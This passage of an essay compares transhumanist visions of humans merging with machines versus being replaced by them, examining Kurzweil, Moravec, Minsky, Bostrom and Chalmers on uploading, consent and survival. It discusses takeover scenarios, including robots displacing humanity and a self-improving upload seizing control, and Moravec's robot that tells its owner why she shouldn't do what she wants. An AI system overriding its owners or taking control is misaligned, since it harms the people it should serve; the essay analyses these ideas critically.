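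More did not promise that merger would keep people as they were. He wrote that he would find "mere survival" inadequate even if relinquishment made survival more likely. He quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who asks how man shall be overcome while cautious people ask how man may be preserved. More suggested that transhumans might be the beings Nietzsche had in mind. He and Joy could therefore have agreed that merger would end humanity in its present form while disagreeing about whether that was desirable.

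They also counted losses differently. Joy feared losing the species. More called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that was already killing people one at a time. He thought relinquishment would condemn billions to die of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He also thought it would fail to protect the species, because the least responsible developers would carry on. For someone who counted individual deaths, as More did, a merger that kept people alive would be nothing like replacement. Casti was asking about the species, so he had much less reason to distinguish the two endings.

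### The Stanford symposium

Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy had shared a stage at Stanford University a month before More published his reply. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised the symposium, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", on 1 April 2000. Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list. It attributed a single claim to Kurzweil and Moravec, that computers would outstrip people and that researchers were working, "perhaps unwittingly", to make themselves obsolete. Its questions included whether people would soon pass "the spiritual baton" to software minds, and whether uploading would become commonplace. The announcement treated uploading as one feature of a world in which machines had replaced humanity and did not suggest that it might be an alternative.

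Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee's account, reports that Hofstadter told an audience of an estimated 700 to 800 people that he had stacked the panel with people who took the possibility of machine minds seriously, because he did not want another debate about whether computers could be conscious. That excluded Searle's objection, which implies that uploading would save nobody. Hofstadter summed up his question as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", meaning 2093, 2493 or any other year ending in 93. This question suited a comparison of the endings better than the official title because it left open whether humanity's successors might include the people they succeeded.

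The speakers spent more time on dates and dangers. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Kurzweil predicted that by 2050 a thousand dollars would buy at least as much computing power as all human brains combined. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* reports that he also expected engineers to scan the brain and reproduce its functions in silicon. Joy warned about engineered diseases, self-replicating nanotechnology and superintelligent robots, and again argued for relinquishment. John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, doubted the timetable because software had improved far more slowly than hardware, but a delay would postpone both endings without favouring either.

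Moravec thought relinquishment was hopeless. In his talk in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he argued that people could develop these technologies on a small scale, and that each slight improvement would help one company grow at another's expense. On robots, he said Kurzweil had already covered nearly everything he would have said. The difference he mentioned was in how machine intelligence would develop. Kurzweil wanted to reverse-engineer the brain, or even make "full downloads", while Moravec expected useful robots to improve by stages, starting with a vacuum cleaner about as intelligent as a guppy. He also suggested uploading as a defence against the diseases that worried Joy, since people could "just become non-biological".

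Moravec was short of time and may have been polite to a fellow speaker, but his remark fits his letter against Searle and suggests that he saw Kurzweil as an ally with a different research plan. The choice of plan could affect which ending came first, though this appears in neither the notes nor his talk. Engineers who reverse-engineer the brain learn much of what they would need for uploading. Moravec's route of improving vacuum cleaners until they can reason makes replacement more likely to arrive before merger is possible, because it might produce superhuman robots before anyone knows how to scan a person.

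Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, challenged the title itself, taking its key words one at a time in *Spiritual Robots*, a transcript of his talk (Kelly, 2010). A later written version, The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, starts with the date and counts in generations of twenty-five years, which puts 2100 only four generations away. Kaplan recorded Kelly's conclusion that there would be many kinds of intelligence, and that they would make people freer without replacing them. Kelly also called robots our "mind children" and said people should train them to be good citizens and eventually let them go. His answer depends on the robots remaining good citizens after that, but Moravec did not expect their good behavior to last.

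By the end, the discussion had largely turned to weapons. A Slashdot commenter recalled that Joy asked for a show of hands on whether nanotechnology favoured attack or defence. About half the hall chose attack and a third chose defence. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, then asked who thought the question needed more study, and more than two-thirds raised their hands. Kurzweil mocked Joy with an invented press release in which Joy gave up developing hardware and software. Half an hour later, according to the Ceptual Institute's report, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything without restraint was probably naive.

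In a 2008 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, Hofstadter said that Kurzweil's future "certainly would spell the end of human life" and that he did not want to be around to see it. In another passage, which Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI* reproduces, he said he was glad that artificial intelligence still had a very long way to go. He enjoyed laughing at the inflexibility of his students' programs, which reminded him how subtle the human mind was. Kurzweil's optimism struck him as deep pessimism about the mind, presumably because it implied that engineers could soon understand a mind well enough to copy and improve it.

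Hofstadter later lost confidence that this was far away. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he returned to the image in the Stanford announcement and said that people would hand the baton to their successors and recede into the background. He thought this might be acceptable if it took hundreds of years, but that it was happening in a few, which terrified him.

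## How did talk of merger soften or hide replacement?

Joy thought that people in Kurzweil's future would gradually replace themselves with their technology. Kurzweil called the same process a merger. Both men were describing a world in which hardly anyone thinks with a biological brain, but Kurzweil's word makes the change sound like something people do rather than something that happens to them. Other writers of the time used similar wording, which made it easy to lose track of who would still be alive at the end. Yet they often stated the disturbing part outright, sometimes on the same page, so they can hardly be accused of hiding it.

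### Redefining "human"

In the prologue to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that before the end of the twenty-first century, human beings would no longer be the most intelligent or capable entities on the planet. He then wrote, "Actually, let me take that back," and explained that the truth of the prediction depended on how people defined "human". He expected that definition to be that century's main political and philosophical issue.

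Taking the sentence back doesn't change the forecast. Kurzweil still predicted that by 2099 beings that run on software would far surpass any biological brain, and that some of them would call themselves human. The only open question is whether to call them that.

Redefining "human" can be done in good faith. Kurzweil listed the artificial hips, heart valves and skin that people already had, and nobody thinks a woman stops being human when she gets a new hip. It is harder to say whether she would still be human after replacing every other part. But people who worry about humans being surpassed probably want to know what will happen to them and to people like them, and being told that their successors will also be called human doesn't answer that.

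Kurzweil treated the word "machine" in the same way. Readers might be troubled that the essence of their thinking would migrate to machinery, but he told them that much of this uneasiness came from "our concept of the word machine", which would "evolve along with our minds". He may have been right. But the people whose concept had evolved would already have merged, so their comfort is poor evidence for someone still deciding whether to merge.

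Kurzweil later spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill and defined humans as the "species that inherently seeks to extend our own horizons" (quoted in Robert Geraci, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, 2010). A restless machine would fit this definition better than a contented person who wanted no implants. In a 2001 talk for Edge, he said that anyone who thought human beings were fine as they are was indulging in "a misplaced fond remembrance of what human beings used to be". He used the past tense even though everyone alive was still that kind of human being.

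### Who "we" are

"We will be software, not hardware," Kurzweil wrote in his chapter on building new brains. There, "we" means his readers and the copies that engineers might make of their brains. In the epilogue, it also includes machines that were never people. Kurzweil imagined "our descendants and their technology" destroying an asteroid on its way to Earth, and added in brackets that there was no distinction to make between the descendants and the technology. He ended the book by calling the fate of the universe a decision that "we will intelligently consider when the time is right". The "we" who may one day make that decision are minds that grew out of human technology, perhaps including some uploaded people.

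People often use "we" loosely. Someone born in 1980 can say that we landed on the Moon, and no one thinks she was there. But someone reading about uploading mainly wants to know whether she herself will survive. "We will be software" could mean that she will live on in a computer, or that she will be dead and computers will contain other minds.

In his talk for Edge, Kurzweil said that "we" would merge with our technology and put machines inside our own brains, but this "we" left out the people who would refuse. He called them "biological humanity" and said that the machines would appear to be "their transcendent servants". He added that meeting all their needs would take a very tiny fraction of the machines' thinking, and that these people would not notice most of the rest.

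In Kurzweil's account, people who stay biological would depend on the care of minds whose activity they mostly could not detect. "Servants" is an odd word for such minds, because servants take orders and Kurzweil did not say that biological people would give any. His word "appear" suggests he knew the arrangement might look different to the minds themselves.

The word "merger" suggests two partners who each bring something substantial. When Molly tells Kurzweil in 2099 that she and George have merged, he asks whether it is like a corporate merger, and she says it is more like joining two societies. His comparison is better, because companies also call it a merger when a giant buys a tiny firm. By Kurzweil's figures for 2099, all the biological brains on Earth would contribute one part in 10²⁹ of the world's computation.

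### One small step at a time

Worried by Kurzweil's and Moravec's books, Joy flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with his friend Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines. Joy showed Hillis the passages that disturbed him. Hillis immediately replied that the changes in Kurzweil's scenario, in which people merge with robots, would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy was only half surprised, because Kurzweil's book quoted Hillis as saying that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200.

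Hillis predicted that nobody would object strongly enough to stop the change, because nobody would have to accept all of it at once. He could be right even if the change turned out to be a disaster, since people can get used to a series of small losses that they would have refused if they had come together.

Suppose that each upgrade preserves 99 per cent of whatever a person values about being human. Many people would accept that in return for a better memory or ten more years of life. After *n* upgrades, the share that remains is

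0.99ⁿ

which is about 37 per cent after a hundred upgrades and less than 1 per cent after five hundred. No single upgrade took more than one part in a hundred of what was left.

A person might keep upgrading because she compares each change with how she was the day before, not with how she was at the start. The upgrades also change her judgement, and she has already had 299 by the time she considers the three-hundredth. Refusing also becomes harder as her colleagues and friends upgrade without her. In Kurzweil's 2099, people without implants cannot hold a meaningful conversation with people who have them. Joy warned that "small, individually sensible advances" could add up to great power and great danger, and he blamed people's habit of accepting each new thing as soon as it became familiar.

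Small steps can also lead somewhere good. A four-year-old gradually becomes an adult and loses most of her childhood traits, but few adults think the child died. If each upgrade adds more than it takes away, the sum above omits the gains. Gradual change therefore doesn't show whether merger would be a loss, but it does mean people may never face a moment when they have to decide.

Moravec used gradual change to argue that nothing would be lost. Platt reports that Moravec, while in high school, suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. There may be no such point, but the end could still differ from the beginning, just as day differs from night even though no particular minute separates them.

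Moravec described the robots' rise as a series of purchases. People would choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learned, then one that claimed to be conscious and had their interests at heart. The next model would be more intelligent and would explain to its owner why she shouldn't do what she wanted to do. Moravec said that he was only giving people a choice. But he listed no choice about whether robot companies should go on to evolve unsupervised in space, which is how he expected humanity to end. Shortly before, he had told Platt that progress is "inflicted on people", and when Platt asked about those who disliked it, he replied, "they'll get used to it!"

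### Starting with the sick

Kurzweil introduced neural implants with a scene from a French clinic. Nurses wheel in patients with advanced Parkinson's disease, who lie motionless. A doctor throws a switch, and the patients get up, walk about and calmly describe how they overcame their symptoms. Electrodes in their brains have quietened two small regions that the disease had made overactive. Kurzweil then described cochlear implants, an experimental retinal implant, and German researchers who controlled a living leech's movements from a computer. He concluded that everyone would eventually find the benefits of such devices "difficult to resist".

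In Kurzweil's forecast, such treatments lead to implants for healthy people and finally to uploading. Each stage uses some of the same technology as the one before, but the patient recovers because the treatment leaves her brain in place and helps it work. Her recovery shows that electronics can influence neurons, but not that electronics can replace all of them and leave her alive.

Kurzweil made an existing brain implant sound closer to a replacement for brain tissue than it was. In the book he correctly explained that the electrodes in a Parkinson's implant inhibit overactive regions. Two years later, in a talk for Edge, he said that the implant "actually replaces the cortical neurons themselves" that the disease destroys. It doesn't replace any neurons, and the cells whose loss causes the main symptoms are in the midbrain, not the cortex. This was probably a slip, but it presented a device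 that calms part of the brain as one that substitutes for it, which was the precedent he needed.

It was still fair to predict that brain implants would start with patients. Surgeons would not open a healthy person's skull to test an unproven device, and the companies that now want to connect healthy people to AI are also starting with patients. Kurzweil also acknowledged the technology's limits, reporting that only about 10 per cent of deaf people with cochlear implants could follow a conversation on an ordinary telephone.

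For the later stages, Kurzweil switched from medical language to the language of software, in which porting a program means adapting it to run on a different kind of computer. People would begin with "partial porting", such as replacing ageing memory circuits, and would eventually port their entire "mind file". He admitted that they would feel nostalgia for their "humble carbon-based roots", but pointed out that people also felt it for vinyl records. This comparison leaves out the risk that the person herself could be lost in the transfer, whereas someone who replaces a record with a compact disc is still there to listen to the music.

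### Children and heirs

Most parents expect and want their children to outlive them and inherit what they own. Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children", which made the end of humanity seem like something people already accept in their own families.

When Platt said that the machines would bring about humanity's demise, Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise." The robots would be "a continuation of us", he said, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means its parents' extinction. He also expected the robots to learn everything they knew from people at first, and to imitate human goals and methods.

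The comparison has some force, since a child is not a copy of her parents and people still care about descendants they will never meet. But a couple's children do not prevent the neighbours from having children, whereas Moravec's robots would eventually leave nobody with human descendants on Earth. He also distinguished between merger and replacement elsewhere in the interview, when he said that people could "change ourselves" and could also "build new children", and specified that he meant robot children.

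Minsky took over Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* and used it to join the two endings. He began with Benjamin Franklin's rhyme about being healthy, wealthy and wise, then discussed why people age, citing an octopus that starves itself after spawning but lives twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. He went on to artificial organs, then to devices that extend the brain, and finally to replacing the brain altogether. Up to this point he was telling readers how they might live longer.

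In the section on the future of intelligence, Minsky wrote that nanotechnology should let people construct replacement bodies and brains that would not be limited to the slow pace of biological ones. Computer chips already worked millions of times faster than brain cells, he added, and "hence, we could design our 'mind-children'" to think a million times faster than people do. For such a being, half a minute might seem as long as a year. This changes the subject from the reader, who would receive the replacement brain, to the mind-child, who would be someone else. Minsky then asked how many mind-children people should produce, what they should know, and who should choose their attributes, which are questions a person might ask about her offspring but not about her own survival.

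Earlier in the essay, Minsky had given a good reason to distinguish merger from replacement. He wrote that you cannot exchange your brain for another and remain the same person, because you would lose the knowledge and processes that make up your identity. A mind designed from scratch never had that knowledge, so by Minsky's own standard it does not continue anyone's life. He was therefore making two predictions, that some people would rebuild themselves and live much longer, and that people would also build new minds that would take over the Earth. He ended with the second, in which "our children" inherit the Earth, and said that people had a duty not to let the work of evolution go to waste. A reader who wanted to live longer could reach the last paragraph without noticing that it promised a future to these new minds instead.

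The title of Minsky's essay in the October 1994 Scientific American is a question about what robots will do, but the answer printed under it, "Yes, as we engineer replacement bodies and brains", is about what people will do to themselves. A reader has to conclude that the robots are us. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), from five months earlier, also sounds like it is about uploading. But its abstract compares the development of robots with animal evolution, from machines as simple as single-celled organisms to ones that would learn like mammals. Machines that develop this way might have minds like ours without having the mind of any particular person.

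### Salvation in a new body

Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks this vocabulary appealed to so many people because Moravec, Kurzweil and their allies were retelling an old religious story. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live there.

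In his 2010 article, Geraci finds alienation, a heaven and new bodies in the books about robots. People are alienated by their bodies, which learn slowly, forget quickly and then die. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about a person's death. Cyberspace replaces heaven, uploading provides the new body, and the dead are resurrected as simulations. In the ancient texts God has arranged all this in advance, while in the modern ones evolution and the exponential growth of computing make it inevitable.

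If Geraci is right, Western readers had already heard a story in which losing the body was good news. Casti counted the end of biological humanity as the end of a species, but in a story about salvation the same event is a rescue. In the religious version, God guarantees that the person who rises is the one who died. The robot version has no such guarantee, so it describes a rescue only if a copy of someone's brain is that person, and it doesn't apply to machines that were never people.

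Geraci's evidence is strongest for the resemblance, which he documents with passages from several books, and weaker for its origin. He attributes these beliefs to the influence of Jewish and Christian tradition, but people without that tradition also fear death, and an engineer might arrive at uploading just by thinking about computers. To show that religion makes a difference, he points to Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas allow a robot to have a spirit or take part in sacred rituals without anyone having to escape the body. The contrast is helpful, but Geraci says researchers need considerably more data on it.

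Not all the authors fit the pattern. Geraci notes that Warwick wanted people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Moravec fits less well than Geraci suggests, because the uploaded people in his supposed heaven have to compete for room to exist, and those who keep up eventually stop being human.

A religious pattern doesn't make a forecast false, either. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci observes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, which is a reason to doubt this one. But he also acknowledges that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike most prophets, could point to technical achievements.

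### Was anyone hiding the ending?

A critic who wanted to show that an author deliberately hid replacement would need evidence that the author knew his ending was a replacement and chose his words to keep readers from noticing. Private letters or early drafts might provide that evidence, but the published texts mostly suggest that authors did not hide it deliberately.

Moravec is the easiest to clear of hiding replacement. He told Platt outright that humanity would not last long, and only afterwards argued that this was no demise. He was trying to persuade people with that argument, but he had already said what he expected to happen.

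Kurzweil is a harder case, because he wrote openly that biological brains would do a shrinking share of thinking. Even on the contents page of his book, he states that software-based humans will vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons. He also gave the worst fears to an invented reader who argues with him between chapters. When she asks how human beings will fare against intelligent machines, he reminds her of what happened to the Neanderthals and to the indigenous peoples of the Americas. She supposes that if people can't beat the machines they will have to join them, and he says they will.

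At the end of the same conversation, Kurzweil's invented questioner says she still has a sense that "we're doomed", because a copy of her would be happy while she was still stuck in her old brain. Kurzweil replies that there is "a little glitch in this regard" and that he is sure people will solve it. He probably wasn't trying to hide the problem, since he invented the character who raises it. But he passes over it with a joke, and a reader may feel reassured simply because he has mentioned her objection.

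Kurzweil comes closest to hiding replacement when he uses the phrase "software-based humans", which covers both people who have uploaded and machines that were never people. The book's contents page makes clear that software will win, but he never said how many of the winners would be uploaded people. The book doesn't show whether he left this out on purpose or hadn't thought about it.

Kurzweil may also have meant what he said about survival. He saw strong arguments on both sides of whether an upload is the same person as the original. One argument that it is was that people are patterns anyway, since the particles in their bodies are always changing. If this is right, "we will be software" is a literal forecast, and a critic who calls it a euphemism is assuming that people are not patterns. This defence works only for uploads. To count the other machines as "us", Kurzweil also had to believe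 that a mind is human if its design comes from human brains. He seems to have believed this, and he said so in print.

Geraci credits these writers with "intellectual honesty", meaning that they were open about their spiritual aims. But a sincere writer can still choose his words to win people over. Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences before writing his essay, and was amazed that at least three-quarters of them seemed to think human lives were already too long. It worried him that so many were resigned to dying, so he had good reason to make the future sound inviting.

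The books alone cannot show whether their wording misled anyone. Some readers were not reassured. Casti was sarcastic about the comfort Kurzweil offered, and Joy was alarmed. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas. But most of these readers worked in computing or mathematics and may have noticed things that the general public did not. Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, mainly through a hobby website, and found that 30 per cent had read at least one of these books, but that figure does not show what they took from them.

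A better test would be to give one group of readers Kurzweil's chapter on 2099 and another group the same chapter with "software-based minds" in place of "software-based humans", then ask both groups how many people had survived the century. Without such an experiment, the best evidence that readers could be misled is that the Kirkus reviewer concluded from *Mind Children* that the robots would not take over.

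## Did the difference matter morally?

In a 2010 paper on the Singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers listed four options for people in a world of superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. In inferiority, they share a world, but people are inferior to the machines. In integration, people become superintelligent too, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading their minds and enhancing the uploads.

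Replacement can mean extinction, isolation or inferiority. Moravec's legal border between Earth and space was an attempt at isolation, and Warwick's labourers of 2050 are an example of inferiority. Merger means integration for everyone who joins. In Kurzweil's 2099, the position of the MOSHs, who think with unenhanced neurons, falls between isolation and inferiority.

Chalmers ranked the options by self-interest. He thought that isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere, and that inferiority would make their lives less significant and might be unworkable because the machines would run much faster. He preferred integration, where people would be the machines' peers, though he accepted that keeping up would probably mean giving up the biological brain entirely.

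His worry about significance seems overstated. Nearly everyone is already worse than somebody else at everything they do, and a woman raising a child does not find it pointless just because others are better parents. Inferiority is frightening mainly because those who are superior could take people's homes or kill them. A ranking by self-interest also leaves out anyone who pays for another person's integration. A moral comparison has to consider how many living people survive, who has access, whether they choose freely, and what happens to the things they value.

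### Counting survivors

Suppose that people merge by uploading, and that the scan destroys the original brain. Then

expected survivors by merging = *N* × *a* × *c* × *p*

where *N* is the number of people alive, *a* is the share with access, *c* is the share of those who accept, and *p* is the probability that uploading preserves a person. Take eight billion people and set each of the other factors at one half. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The result is 8 billion × ½ × ½ × ½, or one billion.

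Access matters as much as metaphysics here, because giving everyone access to uploading would double the result to two billion, and so would certainty that uploading works. Writers in the 1990s argued at length about whether an upload would be the same person but said much less about who would have access.

However, *p* is unlike the other factors. Access and acceptance vary from person to person, but whether uploading preserves people probably has the same answer for everyone. If so, either all two billion people who upload survive or none do, and one billion is only the average of those two outcomes.

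If *p* is zero, nobody survives by merging, however cheap and popular it is. According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, argues that uploading will not work. He thinks the usual talk of "transferring" a mind treats it like a soul that can move to a new place, when a scan only makes a copy. Searle's view that computation does not produce consciousness also implies that *p* is zero.

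The formula omits the six billion people who do not upload. If each of them has a probability *s* of surviving as a biological human, uploading changes the expected number of survivors by

*N* × *a* × *c* × (*p* − *s*)

so it saves lives only if *p* is greater than *s*. With *p* at one half and *s* at 0.9, uploading two billion people would cost 800 million expected lives. With *s* at 0.1, it would save 800 million. Destructive uploading is therefore a rescue only if staying biological is more dangerous than being scanned. Over a long enough period it is very dangerous, because people age and die. This is why Max More, who counted deaths one at a time, found merger so attractive even without hostile robots.

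Implants avoid most of this problem, at least while they are modest, because the person keeps her brain.

### Agar's wager

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) set aside the metaphysical question of whether uploading would work. He argued that uploading is irrational for anyone who cares about her own future, because the risk of failure can never be eliminated. He called this argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's wager about God, and had first made it in his book *Humanity's End*.

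| | Uploading preserves people | Uploading does not preserve people |
|---|---|---|
| **She uploads** | She lives on, greatly enhanced | She dies |
| **She refuses** | She lives, but misses the enhancement | She lives |

The crucial premise, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) points out, is that uploading has a lower expected payoff than refusing. Let an uploaded life be worth *U*, the rest of a biological life *H*, and death nothing. Uploading is then the better bet if

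*p* × *U* > *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H*/*U*

If an uploaded life is worth ten times as much as a biological one, a person should upload whenever the chance of success is above 10 per cent. Kurzweil promised something close to immortality, which makes the uploaded life so valuable that even a slim chance of success might be enough. Agar responded by giving the biological life a higher value. A society that could upload brains would probably also have excellent medicine, so a person who refused might have a very long and healthy life ahead of her.

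The philosopher Neil Levy was not convinced, although he took no position on whether uploading would be rational. According to IEET's account of the debate, he objected that Agar's principle of rational choice could not properly guide action. Surgery and air travel also carry a risk of death that nobody can eliminate, so a principle that ruled out every such risk would rule out almost everything. Agar therefore has to show that the risk of uploading is large compared with the benefit, and for that he needs the metaphysics he had set aside. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes how the two continued the argument in the journal *AI and Society*.

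The wager is weakest for someone who is dying. She has almost no biological life left, so *H* is close to zero and even a small chance of survival is worth taking. *killed by bad philosophy*, an essay for the Brain Preservation Foundation, reverses the wager in this way. It imagines people a century from now asking in disbelief why their grandparents refused to have their brains preserved and uploaded, and concluding that they died of ignorance and superstition. The essay is too confident that science has identified the self with a pattern of neural circuits. Even if the circuits store all of a woman's memories and personality, a second set with the same layout might be somebody else, though a dying reader needs only a chance that it would be her.

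Competition from machines also weakens the wager. Agar's healthy refuser has a long life ahead of her only if the machines leave her alone. If Moravec was right about the machines that would eventually come back from space, *H* is much smaller than she thinks, and uploading needs a lower probability of success to be the better bet. Her reason to risk merger therefore gets stronger the worse replacement would be.

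Waiting for evidence would not help her much, because an upload would report that it had survived whether or not it had.

### Schneider on suicide by enhancement

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, rejects uploading outright. She told Nautilus that the result "wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you", and that uploading would therefore be suicide. She also thinks people could end their lives by adding too many implants. In *The Future of the Mind*, a talk for Edge, Schneider (2019) described someone who adds a chip for working memory, years later another to connect to the internet, and then one enhancement after another. Schneider asked at what point this person would no longer be herself.

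*Should You Merge With A.I.?*, an opinion article, argues that a person has some essential properties and ceases to exist if she loses one. A superintelligent being that lacked them would be somebody else, so its long life would do her no good. Anyone who knowingly traded an essential property for intelligence would in effect be killing herself. The article acknowledges that philosophers do not agree on what these properties are. A customer therefore cannot check that an upgrade will preserve them, so the argument is a warning about that risk rather than a proof that merging is fatal.

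According to TNW (2019), Schneider thinks that replacing parts of the brain with a few chips would not be dire, but that a dividing line at 15 or 75 per cent would be arbitrary.

Chalmers used the same difficulty to argue that gradual uploading could preserve a person. He imagined replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain every month with silicon circuits that did exactly the same job. If the man survives each replacement, he is still himself after a hundred months, when no neurons are left. If he is not, one of the replacements must have killed him, and it seems absurd that losing 1 per cent of his neurons, or even a single one, could do so. He made a similar argument about consciousness. It seems incredible that consciousness would vanish when one neuron was replaced, and almost as incredible that it would slowly fade while the man sincerely insisted that nothing had changed.

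This is a good reply to Schneider's claim about uploading, though it assumes that circuits can duplicate everything relevant that neurons do. It is less effective against her worry about enhancement, because Chalmers's man thinks exactly as he did before, whereas an enhancement is meant to change how someone thinks.

Chalmers was unsure about uploading a whole brain at once. If the scan left the original man unharmed, most people would call the upload a copy, and it is hard to see how destroying him would turn the copy into him. In a 2009 survey, 931 professional philosophers considered a similar case, in which a teleporter destroys a person and rebuilds her from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that she survives, and 31 per cent the view that she dies. This split can't be read as a value for *p*, and uploading also raises the question of whether a computer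 can be conscious. But the split does suggest that a value near zero or one would be overconfident.

A different reply to Schneider is based on Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is how much of a person's psychology continues, which can be a matter of degree. On this view, a woman who slowly becomes superintelligent would not commit suicide at any particular moment, though less and less of her might remain. The gap between merger and replacement also narrows, because a greatly altered upload may keep only a little of the original person, and a robot brought up by a woman to share her projects and sense of humour might carry on a little of her too.

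The word "suicide" is also misleading for most people who would upload, because they would expect to survive. If they were wrong, their deaths would be more like fatal accidents, and the company that sold them the procedure might be responsible.

### Consent under competition

In Moravec's account, robots displace people without asking them, whereas in Kurzweil's nobody has to get an implant. That is a large moral difference if people can refuse and still live decently. But the defensive argument for merging rests on the premise that they can't, because those who refuse fall behind. In her Edge talk, Schneider said that decisions about the future of the mind should be cultural and individual, and that AI companies should not make them. But individual decisions can settle the cultural one, because once most people have implants, someone who would have preferred a world without them has to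 choose between an implant and exclusion.

Suppose a hundred accountants compete for ten jobs, and an implant makes its user better at the work. The first few to get one are sure of a job, so the others follow. When all hundred have implants, there are still only ten jobs. Clients may get better accounts, but ninety accountants have had brain surgery and are still unemployed. Each had a good reason to accept the implant, but all of them might have voted to ban it.

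Pressure alone doesn't make consent worthless. A woman with cancer can validly consent to an operation even though she will die without it. Consent is more doubtful when the people selling the remedy also caused the problem, as when a company automates someone's profession and then offers her an implant so that she can compete. Altman's position partly resembles this, since he runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs. But Merge Labs has no such product to sell yet, and many other companies would build AI if OpenAI stopped.

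Whether people are free to merge depends on what happens to those who refuse. Moravec's plan is better than Kurzweil's in this respect, for as long as it works, because its pension for people on Earth means no one has to upload to make a living.

The pressure would continue after uploading. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described uploads that first pay a specialised module to do their arithmetic, then hire one to put their thoughts into words, and finally one to make their personal decisions. Uploads that preferred to do these things themselves would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient competitors would displace them. Someone who agreed to upload in order to stay alive would not have agreed to all this. Later agreement would not mean much either, because uploads can copy themselves almost instantly. The willing could soon outnumber the reluctant,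 and nearly everyone surveyed would then be content.

### Whose values continue?

Chalmers expected uploads and enhanced humans to begin with much the same basic values as other people. Those values are imperfect, but people at least understand the imperfections, and he thought the risks might be smaller than with machines of a non-human design. If he is right, even people who never merge have a reason to prefer merger to replacement, since the more powerful beings around them would probably care about some of the same things. Vinge and Moravec had noticed a drawback, which is that uploads would also inherit human aggression.

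The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* included such an upload in its list of ways that humanity could lose its future. In his scenario, uploading comes before human-level AI. One upload repeatedly improves itself and reaches superhuman ability while everyone else remains roughly at their original level. It can then prevent others from uploading if it wants to. The future would reflect the preferences of a single selfish mind, and at worst that future would be "worse than worthless".

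Bostrom called this kind of disaster a "shriek", in which civilisation reaches an advanced posthuman stage but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. He ordered his lists roughly by probability and put the upload first among the shrieks, ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. He assumed that the uploading had worked perfectly, preserving the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. The outcome is still a merger, because the ruler of the world began as a living person. In the survivor formula, the share with access would be one in eight billion.

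A takeover of this kind needs one unusually selfish person and a sudden jump in ability. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom showed how values could disappear without either. If uploads bought more and more of their abilities from others, they might end up as collections of modules with no conscious mind among them, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. Alternatively, the uploads might stay conscious but work without a break, because those who spent time on friendship, jokes or music would lose out to rivals who didn't. Even guaranteeing every upload an income would not help if they could reproduce freely, since the scheme would quickly go bankrupt.

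Bostrom argued that evolution could not be relied on to prevent any of this, and that under some conditions only worldwide coordination could. He did not claim that it would happen. But the possibility shows that a being could descend from humans without keeping human values. A robot built to love music and conversation might preserve more of what people care about than an upload that had given up both to pay for computing time.

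### Particular people or the world as a whole

Two hypothetical futures each contain ten billion happy minds. In one, the minds are today's people, who uploaded successfully. In the other, those people died painlessly, and robots then built ten billion new minds that are just as happy.

Some philosophers hold that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. On this view, replacement is far worse than merger because ten billion people lose lives that could have continued. The happiness of the new minds does not make up for this loss, since not creating them would not have wronged them. Other philosophers think only the value of the resulting world counts, so they consider the two futures equally good.

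On the second view, replacement could even be better. Chalmers acknowledged that, given a choice between enhancing humans and creating an objectively better species, the moral calculation could go either way. Moravec estimated that an upload's simulated body and surroundings might need a thousand times as much storage as her mind. If artificial minds could be equally happy without a body, the storage needed for one upload could hold about a thousand of them. Anyone who wanted as much happiness as possible would then have to favour the artificial minds.

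Some people welcomed the change that Joy warned about. In a reply titled *I'm glad the future doesn't need us*, a play on Joy's own title, the philosopher John Messerly (2003) criticised what his subtitle calls "Joy's pessimistic futurism". Being glad makes sense for someone who judges the future by the quality of its inhabitants and expects them to be better than we are. It also makes sense for someone like More, who hoped that people living now would be among them. These reasons differ because only the first would still hold if everyone now alive were going to die.

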